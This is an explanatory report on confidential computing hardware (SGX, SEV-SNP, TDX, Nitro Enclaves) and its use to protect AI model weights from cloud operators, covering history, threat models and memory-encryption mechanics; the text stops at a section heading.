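# Confidential computing in the shared cloud and the protection of AI model weights

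## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques that keep a running program's memory secret from the people who operate the computer. Cloud companies offer it to customers who process medical records, payment data and other sensitive material on rented servers. Developers of large AI models also want to use it to run their models on other people's machines without disclosing the models to the machines' owners. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs (the parallel processors on which large models run), now advertises the technique to builders of frontier models on its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, for use in the data centres of cloud companies and ordinary enterprises.

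The developer mainly wants to protect the model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture, the order and layout of the operations that use them, can run the model.

### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use, which means it is in a processor or its memory while a program works on it. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine and effective. A thief who steals an encrypted disk or records an encrypted connection gets only ciphertext. This encryption doesn't protect data in use, because the processor needs the actual values to compute.

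Running a trained model on an input, called inference, consists mostly of multiplying numbers derived from the input by matrices of weights, layer after layer. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, the processor needs the 0.5 to get 2. Multiplying by an ordinary encrypted version of the weight would produce nonsense. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of the computation.

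Cryptographers know ways around this. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted data, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several machines so that no single machine has access to the secret data. Both are far too slow for serving a large model. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring protected virtual machines, cites one multi-party system that runs several hundred times slower than ordinary execution. If it were three hundred times slower, a ten-second answer would take fifty minutes. For now, a running model's weights are unencrypted in some machine's memory, and their safety depends on who else can read that memory.

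### A cloud server from the bottom up

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine rather than a physical one. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, but it shares the underlying hardware with other virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
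|---|---|---|
| Chips: processor, memory modules, GPUs | Hold the data and carry out the computation | Chip makers design them; the cloud operator owns and houses them |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and configures the chips before any operating system loads | Chip makers write the parts closest to the silicon; the operator installs the boot firmware and schedules updates |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Create virtual machines and allot them memory, processor time and devices | The cloud operator |
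| Management systems | Start, stop, move and monitor virtual machines | The cloud operator's staff |
| Virtual machines | Run the customers' own software | One customer each; customers on the same server are co-tenants |

In a conventional cloud, the hypervisor has more power than any other software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one protection design, explains that the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory, choose which physical memory it occupies, intercept its interrupts, control its devices, and pause, copy or move it. Copying alone is enough to expose a developer's model weights, since a snapshot of a virtual machine that is serving a model contains them. Cloud operators limit these powers with background checks on staff, access audits and segmented networks. These controls are administrative and leave the architecture unchanged,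 as Asad and colleagues point out, so an intruder who takes over the hypervisor still gets everything it can reach.

A customer can also rent a whole server, an arrangement called bare metal. This removes the co-tenants and usually the operator's hypervisor, but the operator still controls the boot firmware, the management systems and the building.

Protection against the hypervisor has to start in the hardware beneath it. Better software inside the virtual machine cannot provide that protection, because every layer depends on the layers below it and an attacker in a lower layer can bypass any defence above.

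### The definition and its three terms

The Confidential Computing Consortium is a Linux Foundation project of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), it defines confidential computing as the "protection of data in use" through computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The definition is broader than the technology's usual commercial use, covering phones and a company's own servers as well as clouds, and GPUs and network cards as well as central processors. It does not require encryption, although most products rely on it.

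A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code. The Consortium requires a TEE to prevent unauthorised parties from viewing or changing the data in use inside it, and from changing the code. These parties include the host's operating system and hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. Most TEEs do this partly by encrypting memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. Some TEEs, called enclaves, contain a single program or part of one, while others, called confidential virtual machines, contain a whole virtual machine.

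The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE makes this base smaller. AMD's SEV-SNP, the design that Asad and colleagues describe, removes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the management systems from it. The remaining base consists of AMD's manufacturing, its custody of the root keys, the firmware of a small security processor on the chip and the cryptographic algorithms. The customer now relies largely on one chip maker instead of a whole cloud company and its suppliers.

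The customer's own program also stays in the trusted computing base. *RealmEye* describes an intruder who gets in through a flaw in network-facing software, installs hidden malware and copies the weights out. Memory encryption does not stop this intruder, because the malware runs inside the protected environment.

Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which code it has loaded and which firmware versions are in force. The definition of confidential computing requires it because a dishonest operator could otherwise start an ordinary virtual machine, call it a TEE and receive the customer's secrets. Attestation lets the customer check the machine remotely before sending anything. The check identifies the code but establishes little about its quality. If the customer approves a program with a back door, the hardware will correctly confirm that this program is running.

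The Consortium aims only to make reading a TEE's contents unattractive on economic or logical grounds, and it acknowledges that states and some academic groups weigh the costs differently. It also doesn't promise availability, because whoever controls the power can turn the machine off.

### Three parties and what each wants hidden

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to inference. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants its weights and architecture hidden from the other two. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers, and wants both hidden from the model owner and the cloud provider. The cloud provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to assure its customers that it cannot see their secrets. The provider also worries that the sealed workload may be malicious and may try to break out into its systems, a concern that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust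 Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists alongside those of the other two parties.

Sometimes two of these parties are the same organisation. A hospital may want to run a proprietary model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. The hospital then both owns the data and operates the machines, so the developer must protect the weights from its own customer. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for such deployments, in which the model arrives encrypted.

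A confidential computing system can protect the user's data, the model, or both, so the label "confidential" doesn't specify whose secrets are protected. Google, for example, previewed its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a form of its cloud that customers can place near their data. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) described the preview as protecting prompts and fine-tuning data from the infrastructure's operators. A model owner has to check separately whether the weights are protected.

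### One terabyte and thirty-two bytes

From here on, this report uses the example of a developer whose model has one trillion parameters. The developer stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights make a file of 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). This size is realistic, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. The developer encrypts the file with one 32-byte key and sends it to a rented server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes two eight-GPU systems, the HGX B200 and B300, that support confidential computing across all eight GPUs. Divided evenly, the weights take up 125 gigabytes on each GPU.

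From encrypted file to running model the job goes through these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and places the key with a key broker, a service that releases a key only to a machine whose attestation it has accepted.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted file to storage that the rented server can reach. The operator's staff can copy the file there, but without the key they cannot use it.
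3. The host starts a TEE and loads a program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. This program holds no secrets, so every party can inspect it, and one program can serve many models.
4. The hardware signs an attestation of the program and the firmware, and the program sends it to the key broker.
5. The key broker compares the attestation with the values that the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key, encrypted so that only this TEE can open it.
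6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs, which need protection of their own.
7. The model starts to answer requests.

Up to step 5, encryption lets the developer protect a terabyte of weights by guarding a 32-byte key, which a developer can do well. From step 6, the server holds both the key and the readable weights, and an attacker may target either. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so the key broker's decision in step 5 is usually the developer's last chance to refuse this machine.

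The TEE protects the weights only while they are inside it. An attacker could bypass it by stealing an unencrypted backup from the developer's own network, an example Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention.

### Why weights are unusual secrets

Weights are expensive to make. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites millions of dollars in computing for pre-training alone, and VentureBeat, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Yet the weights are compact enough to copy quickly. The terabyte in the example fits on one ordinary drive and crosses a connection of ten gigabits per second in under fourteen minutes. Nobody can revoke copied weights the way they could a stolen password, and the copy will work for as long as someone has hardware to run it. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because refusing certain customers,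 logging requests, filtering answers and closing accounts all happen in software around the model, which a private copy can run without. This is why concern about theft extends beyond commercial loss, and why the research institute RAND, as Irregular summarises its advice, strongly recommends confidential computing for models with dangerous capabilities.

### Four attackers

Whether the protection is good enough depends on the attacker, and four kinds matter here.

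The co-tenant is another customer whose workload runs on the same physical server. It can run any code inside its own virtual machine. It cannot directly read its neighbour's memory, but it can try to infer secrets from the hardware they share, or try to break out of its virtual machine and take control of the hypervisor.

A hostile host is the operator's own software (the hypervisor, host operating system, boot firmware and management systems) when it is malicious or compromised. The attacker could be a rogue administrator or a foreign intelligence service that has broken into an honest company. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect against this kind of attacker. However, ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, says the technology only makes attacks by the host or co-tenants harder, and judges it insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active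 attacks.

The visitor has brief physical access to the server, as a technician or contractor might. A few minutes are enough to plug in a device or fit a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. One such attack, TEE.fail, takes three minutes, according to an account in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). It also requires control of the operating system's kernel, so the visitor would need the powers of a hostile host.

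The laboratory attacker either has the machine for weeks or controlled part of its supply chain before it reached the data centre. This attacker can open a chip, probe it under an electron microscope, or tamper with it at the factory.

The industry does not agree on which physical attacks confidential computing should protect against. The Consortium includes basic ones, such as monitoring the memory bus or extracting the contents of chilled memory modules, and leaves out only long or invasive attacks on the chip and tampering during its manufacture. Chip makers exclude more of these attacks. Intel's 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail* repeats that attacks with a device on the memory bus are out of scope, and Asad and colleagues say the same of SEV-SNP. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

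The objection is strong for weights on a rented server, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also controls physical access to the machine. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company's control of the software but relies on the company to keep the hardware secure.

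## How enclaves built for one user's computer came to shared cloud servers

Decades before the cloud existed, engineers were building computers that keep secrets from the people who hold them. In a 2026 essay on his blog Unmitigated Risk, the security engineer Ryan Hurst begins the story with the smart card, a plastic card containing a tiny, tamper-resistant computer. The first patents date from the late 1960s, and by the 1980s banks, telecommunications companies and governments were using smart cards for cryptography.

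Hardware security modules brought the same idea to servers. IBM's 4758, which went on sale in the late 1990s, had its own processor and memory in an enclosure that erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. It could also run customers' own programs, but such modules never came into use for ordinary computing. In *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven* (2014), Baumann, Peinado and Hunt described them as the best current practice for protecting secrets in the cloud, but expensive and usually unable to run general-purpose applications. Customers typically kept their keys in the module and decrypted the data on an ordinary server to work on it, which left the data exposed while it was in use.

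On personal computers, one source of demand was copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM). A company that sells a film wants the buyer's computer to play it but not copy it. The patent *Digital rights management operating system* lists three ways to do this: sell a sealed box (as cable companies do), hide the content behind secret formats and tamper-resistant software, or change the general-purpose computer so that it enforces the content owner's rules.

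PC makers also adopted the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip standardised from 2003 onwards. As the computer starts, the TPM stores a cryptographic hash of each piece of software, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes. A remote party can then check which software the computer started. Intel's engineers saw it as a drawback that a TPM normally measures the whole platform, because the developer of one application still has to rely on an entire operating system that other people wrote.

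Intel designed Software Guard Extensions (SGX) to remove that dependence. SGX lets a program set aside part of its memory as an enclave, and the processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. The developer then relies only on the processor and the code inside the enclave. The first processors with SGX went on sale in autumn 2015, according to *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice* (Aumasson, 2016).

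### What Intel wanted SGX for

Intel's engineers described SGX in three papers in 2013, two years before customers could buy it. *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, by McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, gives financial programs, electronic banking and medical records as examples of software that has to keep a secret. *Using Innovative Instructions to Create Trustworthy Software Solutions*, by Hoekstra, Lal and colleagues, describes three applications they built on prototype hardware: a generator of one-time passwords for online banking, a viewer for confidential company documents, and a video chat program.

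The document viewer works much like copy protection. A server stores each document's decryption key and the rules for its use, and releases them only to an enclave that has proved its identity. The enclave decrypts the document, draws the page and logs what the reader does. Hoekstra and colleagues wanted the system to withstand malware, an authorised reader who alters the viewer to copy documents unnoticed, and someone who steals the computer and tries to read keys from its memory.

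The third paper, *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), covers how an enclave proves its identity to a service provider. Two details suggest that the enclave runs on a personal computer. The processor signs with a group signature, which shows that it belongs to a group of genuine processors without revealing which one it is, so services cannot track its owner. The owner can also change a special value before giving the computer to someone else, which makes the old secrets inaccessible.

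Many later accounts call SGX a DRM technology. The messaging service Signal wrote in *Technology preview* that Intel originally designed it for DRM, and Hurst adds the playback of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The Register's *Signal taps up Intel's SGX to (hopefully) stop contacts falling into hackers* (2017) lists copy protection "among other things". Intel's own examples support this broader description, since they include banking passwords and medical records, which have little to do with piracy. As with DRM, though, the examples involve a service sending a secret to a user's computer. Hoekstra and colleagues concentrated on protecting the user's computer because they expected company servers to be better controlled, and in the document example they assumed that the server was secure. They left server protection, including virtual machines and cloud servers, to future work.

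### Researchers turn the enclave around

Other people immediately saw that SGX could be used in the cloud. The research firm Securosis, commenting on Intel's papers, suggested that SGX could matter for cloud computing, for example in managing secret keys. *Intel SGX*, a 2015 post to a cryptography mailing list, said that SGX might serve DRM or let people run private code on leased hardware without the provider seeing what the code does.

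Cloud companies had a commercial reason to pursue this. In an article on Haven, Microsoft (2014) called trust the issue that still held customers back from the cloud. Baumann and colleagues, who built Haven at Microsoft's research division, counted cleaners and security guards among the people cloud customers have to trust. They wanted customers to be able to run existing server programs in a cloud about as securely as on their own machine in a locked cage at a hosting company.

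Haven's developers built it on an emulator supplied by Intel because no SGX processor was available. It placed an entire unmodified application, such as the database SQL Server, in an enclave together with a version of Windows 8 rewritten as a library. The library mattered because ordinary programs use the operating system's responses without checking them. A malicious host could, for example, corrupt a program's data by responding to a request for new memory with an address the program was already using. Haven checked such responses inside the enclave before the application acted on them.

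Baumann and colleagues acknowledged that this went "beyond the original design intent of SGX". They found three limitations in the hardware and proposed fixes. Intel included these in a revised specification, so cloud use influenced SGX's design before the first chip went on sale. One limitation was that an enclave could not receive more memory once it had started. Under the revised rules, the host can offer a running enclave a page of memory, which the enclave must accept before using it.

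*VC3* (Schuster, Costa and colleagues, 2014), also from Microsoft, applied SGX to large data analyses spread over many servers. The customer encrypts the analysis code, attaches a small public program and uploads both. The public program starts in an enclave on each server, proves its identity, receives a key and decrypts the rest. A developer who sends encrypted weights to a rented server follows the same steps. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls all of the provider's software and hardware except the inside of the processor. They reported slowdowns of 8 percent or less, though nobody could yet confirm this on a commercial SGX processor.

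Both teams excluded side channels, which are ways to infer a secret from effects such as timing. Baumann and colleagues argued that application developers could counter the common ones in software, though with considerable overhead.

Signal applied the idea to a public service in 2017. Its app needs to find out which of a user's contacts also use Signal, but the company didn't want its servers to have access to the address book. Signal described its solution as an inversion of the usual SGX arrangement, with the enclave running on Signal's server and the user's phone checking it. Intel followed its customers to the server market, and Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018) quotes it offering SGX on the Xeon E-2100 processor "for cloud and enterprise environments".

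### From enclaves to whole virtual machines

The first version of SGX was a poor fit for large workloads. It could protect about 128 megabytes, and the one-terabyte model in this report's example is more than 7,000 times that size. The strength of the protection caused this limit. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025) explains that SGX originally encrypted memory in a way that also detected altered data and old data put back in place of new, which made large memories impractical. Developers also had to split each application into parts inside and outside the enclave, unless they used a system like Haven.

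In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors. Hurst concludes that the market for desktop copy protection was too small to sustain it. Intel kept SGX on servers in a revised version that handles far larger memories because it omits those two checks.

AMD had meanwhile started from the virtual machine. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which Wilke dates to an announcement in 2015 and Hurst to 2016, encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. AMD added SEV to virtualization hardware that had given the hypervisor full control since 2006, then had to remove some of that control in stages. Under plain SEV, the hypervisor could still read the processor's registers, which hold the values in immediate use, each time the virtual machine paused. A second version, SEV-ES, encrypted the registers as well. Even with SEV-ES, the hypervisor could rearrange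 the virtual machine's memory or restore old contents, since this requires no key. Researchers had already used such changes to defeat SEV in practice when SEV-SNP followed in 2020. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP added hardware checks against them.

Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Hurst's timeline dates it to 2020, and Wilke dates it to 2021. Intel had learned from years of attacks on SGX and built a defence into TDX against single-stepping, an attack in which the host interrupts a protected program after every instruction to follow its progress.

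Cloud providers preferred these designs because they already sold computing by the virtual machine. Wilke calls the attraction "lift-and-shift", meaning that a customer can move an existing virtual machine into a protected one without rewriting its software. Hurst argues that the industry reused existing hardware, rather than wait for hardware designed from the start for an operator the customer does not trust, because it was cheaper and customers wanted something immediately, even with known limitations. In his view, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and the Linux Foundation made this reuse official strategy when they founded the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019.

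In 2020, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced Nitro Enclaves, which are virtual machines with no permanent storage or network connection. They run on a small hypervisor that AWS wrote for its own cloud. Hurst treats them as the exception to the pattern because each enclave has dedicated resources and avoids many of the problems of sharing. But customers must still rely on the provider's hypervisor, and Schuster and colleagues had rejected protection by a hypervisor for this reason in 2014. They wrote that customers could check a measurement of the hypervisor, but that it was unclear how customers could come to trust the code behind it, especially with regular updates.

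None of these designs covered GPUs, so a protected virtual machine would have had to send its weights to an unprotected chip. Hurst dates the business need to 2020, when the language model GPT-3 appeared with 175 billion parameters. He dates the first confidential GPU, NVIDIA's H100, to 2023. By 2025 every major hardware vendor and cloud provider had a confidential computing product.

### Hurst's case against repurposed hardware

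Hurst supports confidential computing and praises Signal's use of it, but he argues that the technology's long record of successful attacks comes from structural weaknesses, which patches for individual flaws can't remove. In his account, Intel designed SGX for a desktop with one user, where the enclave protects a content owner's code from that user. A cloud server has other attackers, including the provider, its hypervisor and the co-tenants. He says the industry moved the hardware to the cloud anyway because it was available. He compares this with text messages, which nobody designed for login codes but which banks and websites adopted for that purpose because every phone could receive them.

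He names five assumptions that held in the original setting and fail in the cloud:

1. The attacker does not share physical hardware with the victim.
2. The platform's owner is not the adversary.
3. Nobody can extract or alter the hardware's root of trust, the keys and code built into the chip on which everything else depends.
4. Checking attestations is someone else's problem.
5. The cost of security in performance is too small to notice.

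According to Hurst, the failures reinforce each other. For example, an attacker who owns the platform also shares hardware with the victim, and the countermeasures reduce speed more than operators of large data centres want.

The second assumption conflicts with Hurst's own account of SGX. In copy protection, the machine's owner is the person most likely to copy the film, and Hurst writes that in the desktop model "the attacker is the machine owner". It also conflicts with Intel's papers. McKeen and colleagues already distrusted the hypervisor and the boot firmware, and they encrypted memory so that someone with a probe could not read, change or replay it. The assumption fits SGX much less well than it fits the TPM, which a company's IT department uses to check its own laptops.

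Sharing hardware with an attacker wasn't new either. Intel had considered this from the beginning, since the malware that Hoekstra and colleagues wanted to resist runs on the same processor as the enclave, with more privileges than an ordinary program. Protection against side channels was missing, and the researchers who proposed SGX for clouds knowingly left it out, so they seem to have foreseen the problem and postponed it.

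Part of Hurst's evidence on the third assumption also comes from a consumer chip rather than a cloud server. Hurst cites the 2026 extraction of a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power chip for inexpensive PCs. If an attacker can extract the root key from such a PC, the assumption was already unsafe on personal computers, where Hurst says it held.

A larger problem for his conclusion is that designs made for clouds have failed too. Wilke's thesis describes successful single-stepping attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX, including a way around TDX's defence. Hurst replies that these designs still share caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor and other tenants. That is true, but it blames shared hardware instead of desktop origins. Wilke traces many such attacks to the host's continuing control of timers and memory, which it needs to divide a server among customers. A design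 with no desktop origins would face the same problem if the provider still controlled those resources. AMD and Intel did reuse ordinary virtualization, in which everyone had trusted the hypervisor.

Hurst's fourth assumption is better supported, although attestations became hard to validate because providers chose to protect whole virtual machines, not because enclaves were designed for the desktop. An SGX enclave has one expected measurement, whereas a virtual machine starts through firmware, a bootloader and an operating system kernel, each with many versions and configurations that can be combined in many ways. Hurst cites a December 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC in which 84 percent called validating attestations their top challenge. SGX enclaves on a cloud server would largely avoid this difficulty, and Hurst says Nitro Enclaves do avoid it because each image has a single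 measurement.

### What the move to the cloud did change

The new setting affected the fifth assumption most. Someone watching a film doesn't notice a small loss of speed, but the same loss across a data centre costs money every hour. Large memories had a similar effect. Intel's first SGX encrypted a small amount of memory very thoroughly, but the server designs cover far more memory less thoroughly.

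This weakened the protection against physical attacks just as the hardware moved into buildings owned by the suspected attacker, the cloud operator. In 2013 Intel's engineers claimed that the desktop design protected against memory probes, an attack the company now calls out of scope, so in this respect the desktop design was stronger than its successors on servers. Weis (2014), in *Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks*, warned that clouds make physical attacks a greater risk because customers can't control who has physical access to the servers. A desktop's owner has physical access to it too, but a cloud operator has thousands of servers and employs people who know how to take them apart.

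On a desktop, an attacker first has to get malware onto the victim's computer, but in a shared cloud anyone with an account can legitimately run code and may end up as a co-tenant on the victim's server. Co-tenants probably matter less for the largest models than for other workloads, because a model that fills all eight GPUs of a server leaves little for anyone else to rent, though the host is still present on every such server.

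Finally, a successful attack can now be worth more. Hurst points out that breaking a desktop enclave yields one DRM key or one media stream, which limits what an attacker would sensibly spend on it. He values the weights of a leading model at billions of dollars in training investment. Several months of work by a specialist team would not be worthwhile for a copy of a film, but could easily be worthwhile if it produced a working copy of such a model.

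## Choosing the processor protection: SGX, SEV-SNP, TDX or Nitro Enclaves

A developer who rents a server for its weights can choose among four established processor protections: Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and AWS's Nitro Enclaves. The host still allocates memory and processor time under all four.

SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX protect memory from the host in two ways. Inside the processor chip, where caches and registers hold data unencrypted, access checks keep other software out. When data leaves the chip for the memory modules, an engine in the memory controller encrypts it. Nitro Enclaves depend on a trusted hypervisor instead.

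Encryption alone isn't enough, because the host normally controls the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations, usually in pages of 4 kilobytes. A virtual machine uses two sets of these tables. Its own operating system keeps the first, which translates a program's address into a guest address, the virtual machine's equivalent of a physical address. The hypervisor keeps the second, which translates the guest address into a real location in memory. A hostile hypervisor can edit the second set to make a program compute with the wrong page.

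### SGX and the protected page cache

An SGX enclave is part of an ordinary process, and the rest of the process can call it only at entry points that the developer fixed in advance. At startup, the host reserves a contiguous range of physical memory that includes the enclave page cache. Enclave pages may reside only in this cache. The processor blocks software outside the enclaves from writing to the reserved range, and returns a fixed value instead of the contents when that software reads from it.

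The operating system still manages the page tables, but the processor keeps a second record for every page in the enclave page cache. According to Wilke, this record lists the enclave that owns the page, the virtual address where the page belongs, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. The processor checks each address translation against the record and blocks the access if they don't match. The operating system can therefore withhold a page, but it can't substitute one enclave page for another. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory before the operating system takes over.

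All SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key, and encryption only protects data that has left the chip. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram et al., 2021), a paper by Intel engineers on the server version of SGX, explains that access checks keep the enclaves apart.

Server SGX allows up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor socket. The example developer's terabyte of weights would fill nearly all the enclave memory of a two-socket server.

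### SEV-SNP and the Reverse Map Table

The encryption keys in SEV-SNP come from the security processor, an ARM core that starts before the main cores. When the hypervisor creates a protected virtual machine, the security processor generates a key for it and loads the key into the memory controller over a path that the main cores cannot read. The hypervisor also assigns the virtual machine an identifying number. Each memory request from the virtual machine carries this number, and the controller uses it to select the key.

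The virtual machine marks each of its pages as private or shared. The controller encrypts private pages with the virtual machine's key, and the virtual machine uses shared pages to exchange data with the host and devices.

To prevent remapping, AMD added the Reverse Map Table, which has one 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. A terabyte of memory has about 244 million pages, so the table takes up about 3.9 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the memory.

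Assigning a page takes two steps. The hypervisor first enters the owner and the guest address with an instruction called RMPUPDATE, which always clears the mark of acceptance. The virtual machine then accepts the page with a second instruction, PVALIDATE, which the hypervisor can't run on its behalf. Asad and colleagues trace what happens when a hypervisor tries to swap a page:

1. Guest address A leads to physical page X. The entry for X names the virtual machine and address A, and the virtual machine has accepted the page. It stores a secret there.
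2. The hypervisor assigns a different page, Y, to the same virtual machine at the same address A. It then changes its own page tables so that A leads to Y. The assignment leaves Y without a mark of acceptance.
3. The virtual machine reads address A. The processor finds the right owner and the right address in the entry for Y, but no acceptance, and raises an exception inside the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine accepted a page at A earlier, so the exception must mean that the hypervisor has changed the page behind it. The virtual machine should shut down.

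The last step depends on the virtual machine's own operating system. If it accepted address A a second time, both X and Y would have valid entries, and the hypervisor could switch between them at any time.

The processor also checks the table when the hypervisor writes to a page, and blocks the write if the page belongs to a virtual machine. It doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because AMD relied on encryption to make them useless. On most SEV-SNP machines, the hypervisor can therefore watch the ciphertext change.

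### TDX and its secure page tables

TDX protects virtual machines that Intel calls trust domains. AMD checks the hypervisor's page tables against a second table, whereas Intel gives control of the page tables for private memory to the TDX module instead of the hypervisor. The module is Intel software that runs in a special processor mode between the hypervisor and the trust domains.

Each trust domain has two sets of second-stage page tables. The hypervisor directly manages the set for shared pages. The TDX module manages the set for private pages, called the secure page tables, which is stored in memory encrypted with the trust domain's key. The trust domain selects which set applies through one bit of the guest address. The hypervisor still chooses which physical pages to provide, but it must go through the module to add them to the secure page tables. The module prevents the same physical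 page from being given to two trust domains, and it notifies a running trust domain when the hypervisor adds a page.

Every trust domain has its own encryption key, which the processor selects using a key number in the upper bits of the physical address. The processor reserves some key numbers for the TDX module and its trust domains, and other software that tries to use a reserved number causes a fault.

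The hypervisor could still reach the same memory under an ordinary key number, so Intel added an ownership bit to every 64-byte line of memory. A write with a reserved key number sets the bit, and any other write clears it. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is set, it receives a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If it overwrites the line, the write succeeds, but the trust domain's next read of that line raises an error that eventually leads the module to terminate the trust domain. The hypervisor can therefore destroy a trust domain's data, but the trust domain will not continue with the altered version.

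*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) identifies the TDX module as the main difference from AMD's design. TDX concentrates enforcement in one firmware monitor, whereas SEV-SNP spreads it over the memory hardware, the Reverse Map Table and the security processor. Das works for AMD, but Intel's TDX documentation supports the description.

The TDX module adds code that customers have to trust. According to Weerasena and colleagues, a Google security review of TDX identified 81 possible attack routes and confirmed ten flaws. AMD's security processor also runs firmware that customers have to trust, so TDX and SEV-SNP differ only in how much of this code there is.

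### Nitro Enclaves and trust in AWS

AWS moved networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards with their own chips, and another chip protects the server's firmware. The small hypervisor left on the main processor does little more than divide cores and memory among virtual machines. The server has no general-purpose host operating system, and AWS says its staff cannot log in to it to read customers' memory.

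A customer creates a Nitro Enclave from a virtual machine it already rents. The hypervisor moves some of this parent machine's cores and memory to the enclave. The enclave can communicate only through a local channel to the parent, so even an administrator with full control of the parent can't read the enclave's memory.

The same hypervisor manages the enclave's second-stage page tables, and no independent hardware checks them. Some of AWS's processors encrypt their memory, which helps against someone who removes a memory module but not against the hypervisor, because the processor decrypts the data for any software that is allowed to access it. AWS also signs the enclave's attestation.

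Nitro Enclaves give customers strong separation from their own administrators and from co-tenants. But they don't offer protection comparable to that of SGX, SEV-SNP or TDX against AWS itself or an intruder who can change its hypervisor.

### What memory encryption reveals

SEV-SNP, TDX and server SGX all encrypt memory with AES, the standard block cipher, in a mode called XEX or its standardised form, XTS. The engine works on blocks of 16 bytes. It combines each block with a tweak, a value calculated from the block's physical address and a secret that the machine generates when it starts. With P for the unencrypted block, C for the ciphertext, K for the key and T for the tweak, the calculation is

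C = AES<sub>K</sub>(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The sign ⊕ means XOR, which flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. A second XOR with the same value restores the original, so the engine decrypts by running the steps in reverse.

Because of the tweak, the same data gives different ciphertext at different addresses. If the tweak is secret, an attacker who copies ciphertext from one address to another gets noise after decryption. The tweak was not secret on AMD's first server processors with SEV. Wilke and other researchers worked out its values and could move ciphertext to plant their own instructions. Later processors generate unpredictable tweaks each time they start.

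However, the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Longer keys, such as the 256-bit keys on newer AMD processors, don't change this.

A toy cipher for single digits shows the consequences. Add the address to the value, multiply by 7, add 3, and keep the last digit. At address 2, the value 4 becomes 5, because 7 × (4 + 2) + 3 = 45. Suppose a program stores three values at that address in turn:

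| Time | Value the program writes | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

An observer without the key sees 5, 0, 5 and learns that the value at time 3 equals the value at time 1. If they also know from the program's public code that it began with a 4, they can read every 5 at this address as a 4. Intel compares the real scheme to a codebook for this reason. In its paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) explains that an attacker can build four separate dictionaries for each 64-byte line, one for each 16-byte block. Programmers can counter this by mixing fresh random data into a block at each write, though this takes extra storage.

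An attacker who can also write to memory doesn't need a dictionary. At time 2 the memory contains 0, which decrypts to 9. The attacker replaces it with the 5 recorded at time 1. The processor subtracts 3, multiplies by 3 (which undoes the multiplication by 7 when only last digits count), subtracts the address and gets 4, a valid but outdated value for this address. This attack is called a replay, and memory has freshness if the processor detects replays.

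Deterministic encryption leaks less about weights than about most data. A program that serves a model writes the weights once and then only reads them, so an observer sees one ciphertext for each block and has no later ones to compare it with. According to Intel's paper, the encryption works best in this case. The cryptographic keys in the same memory are more exposed, because a program repeatedly writes intermediate results while computing with a key.

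### The integrity tree that servers gave up

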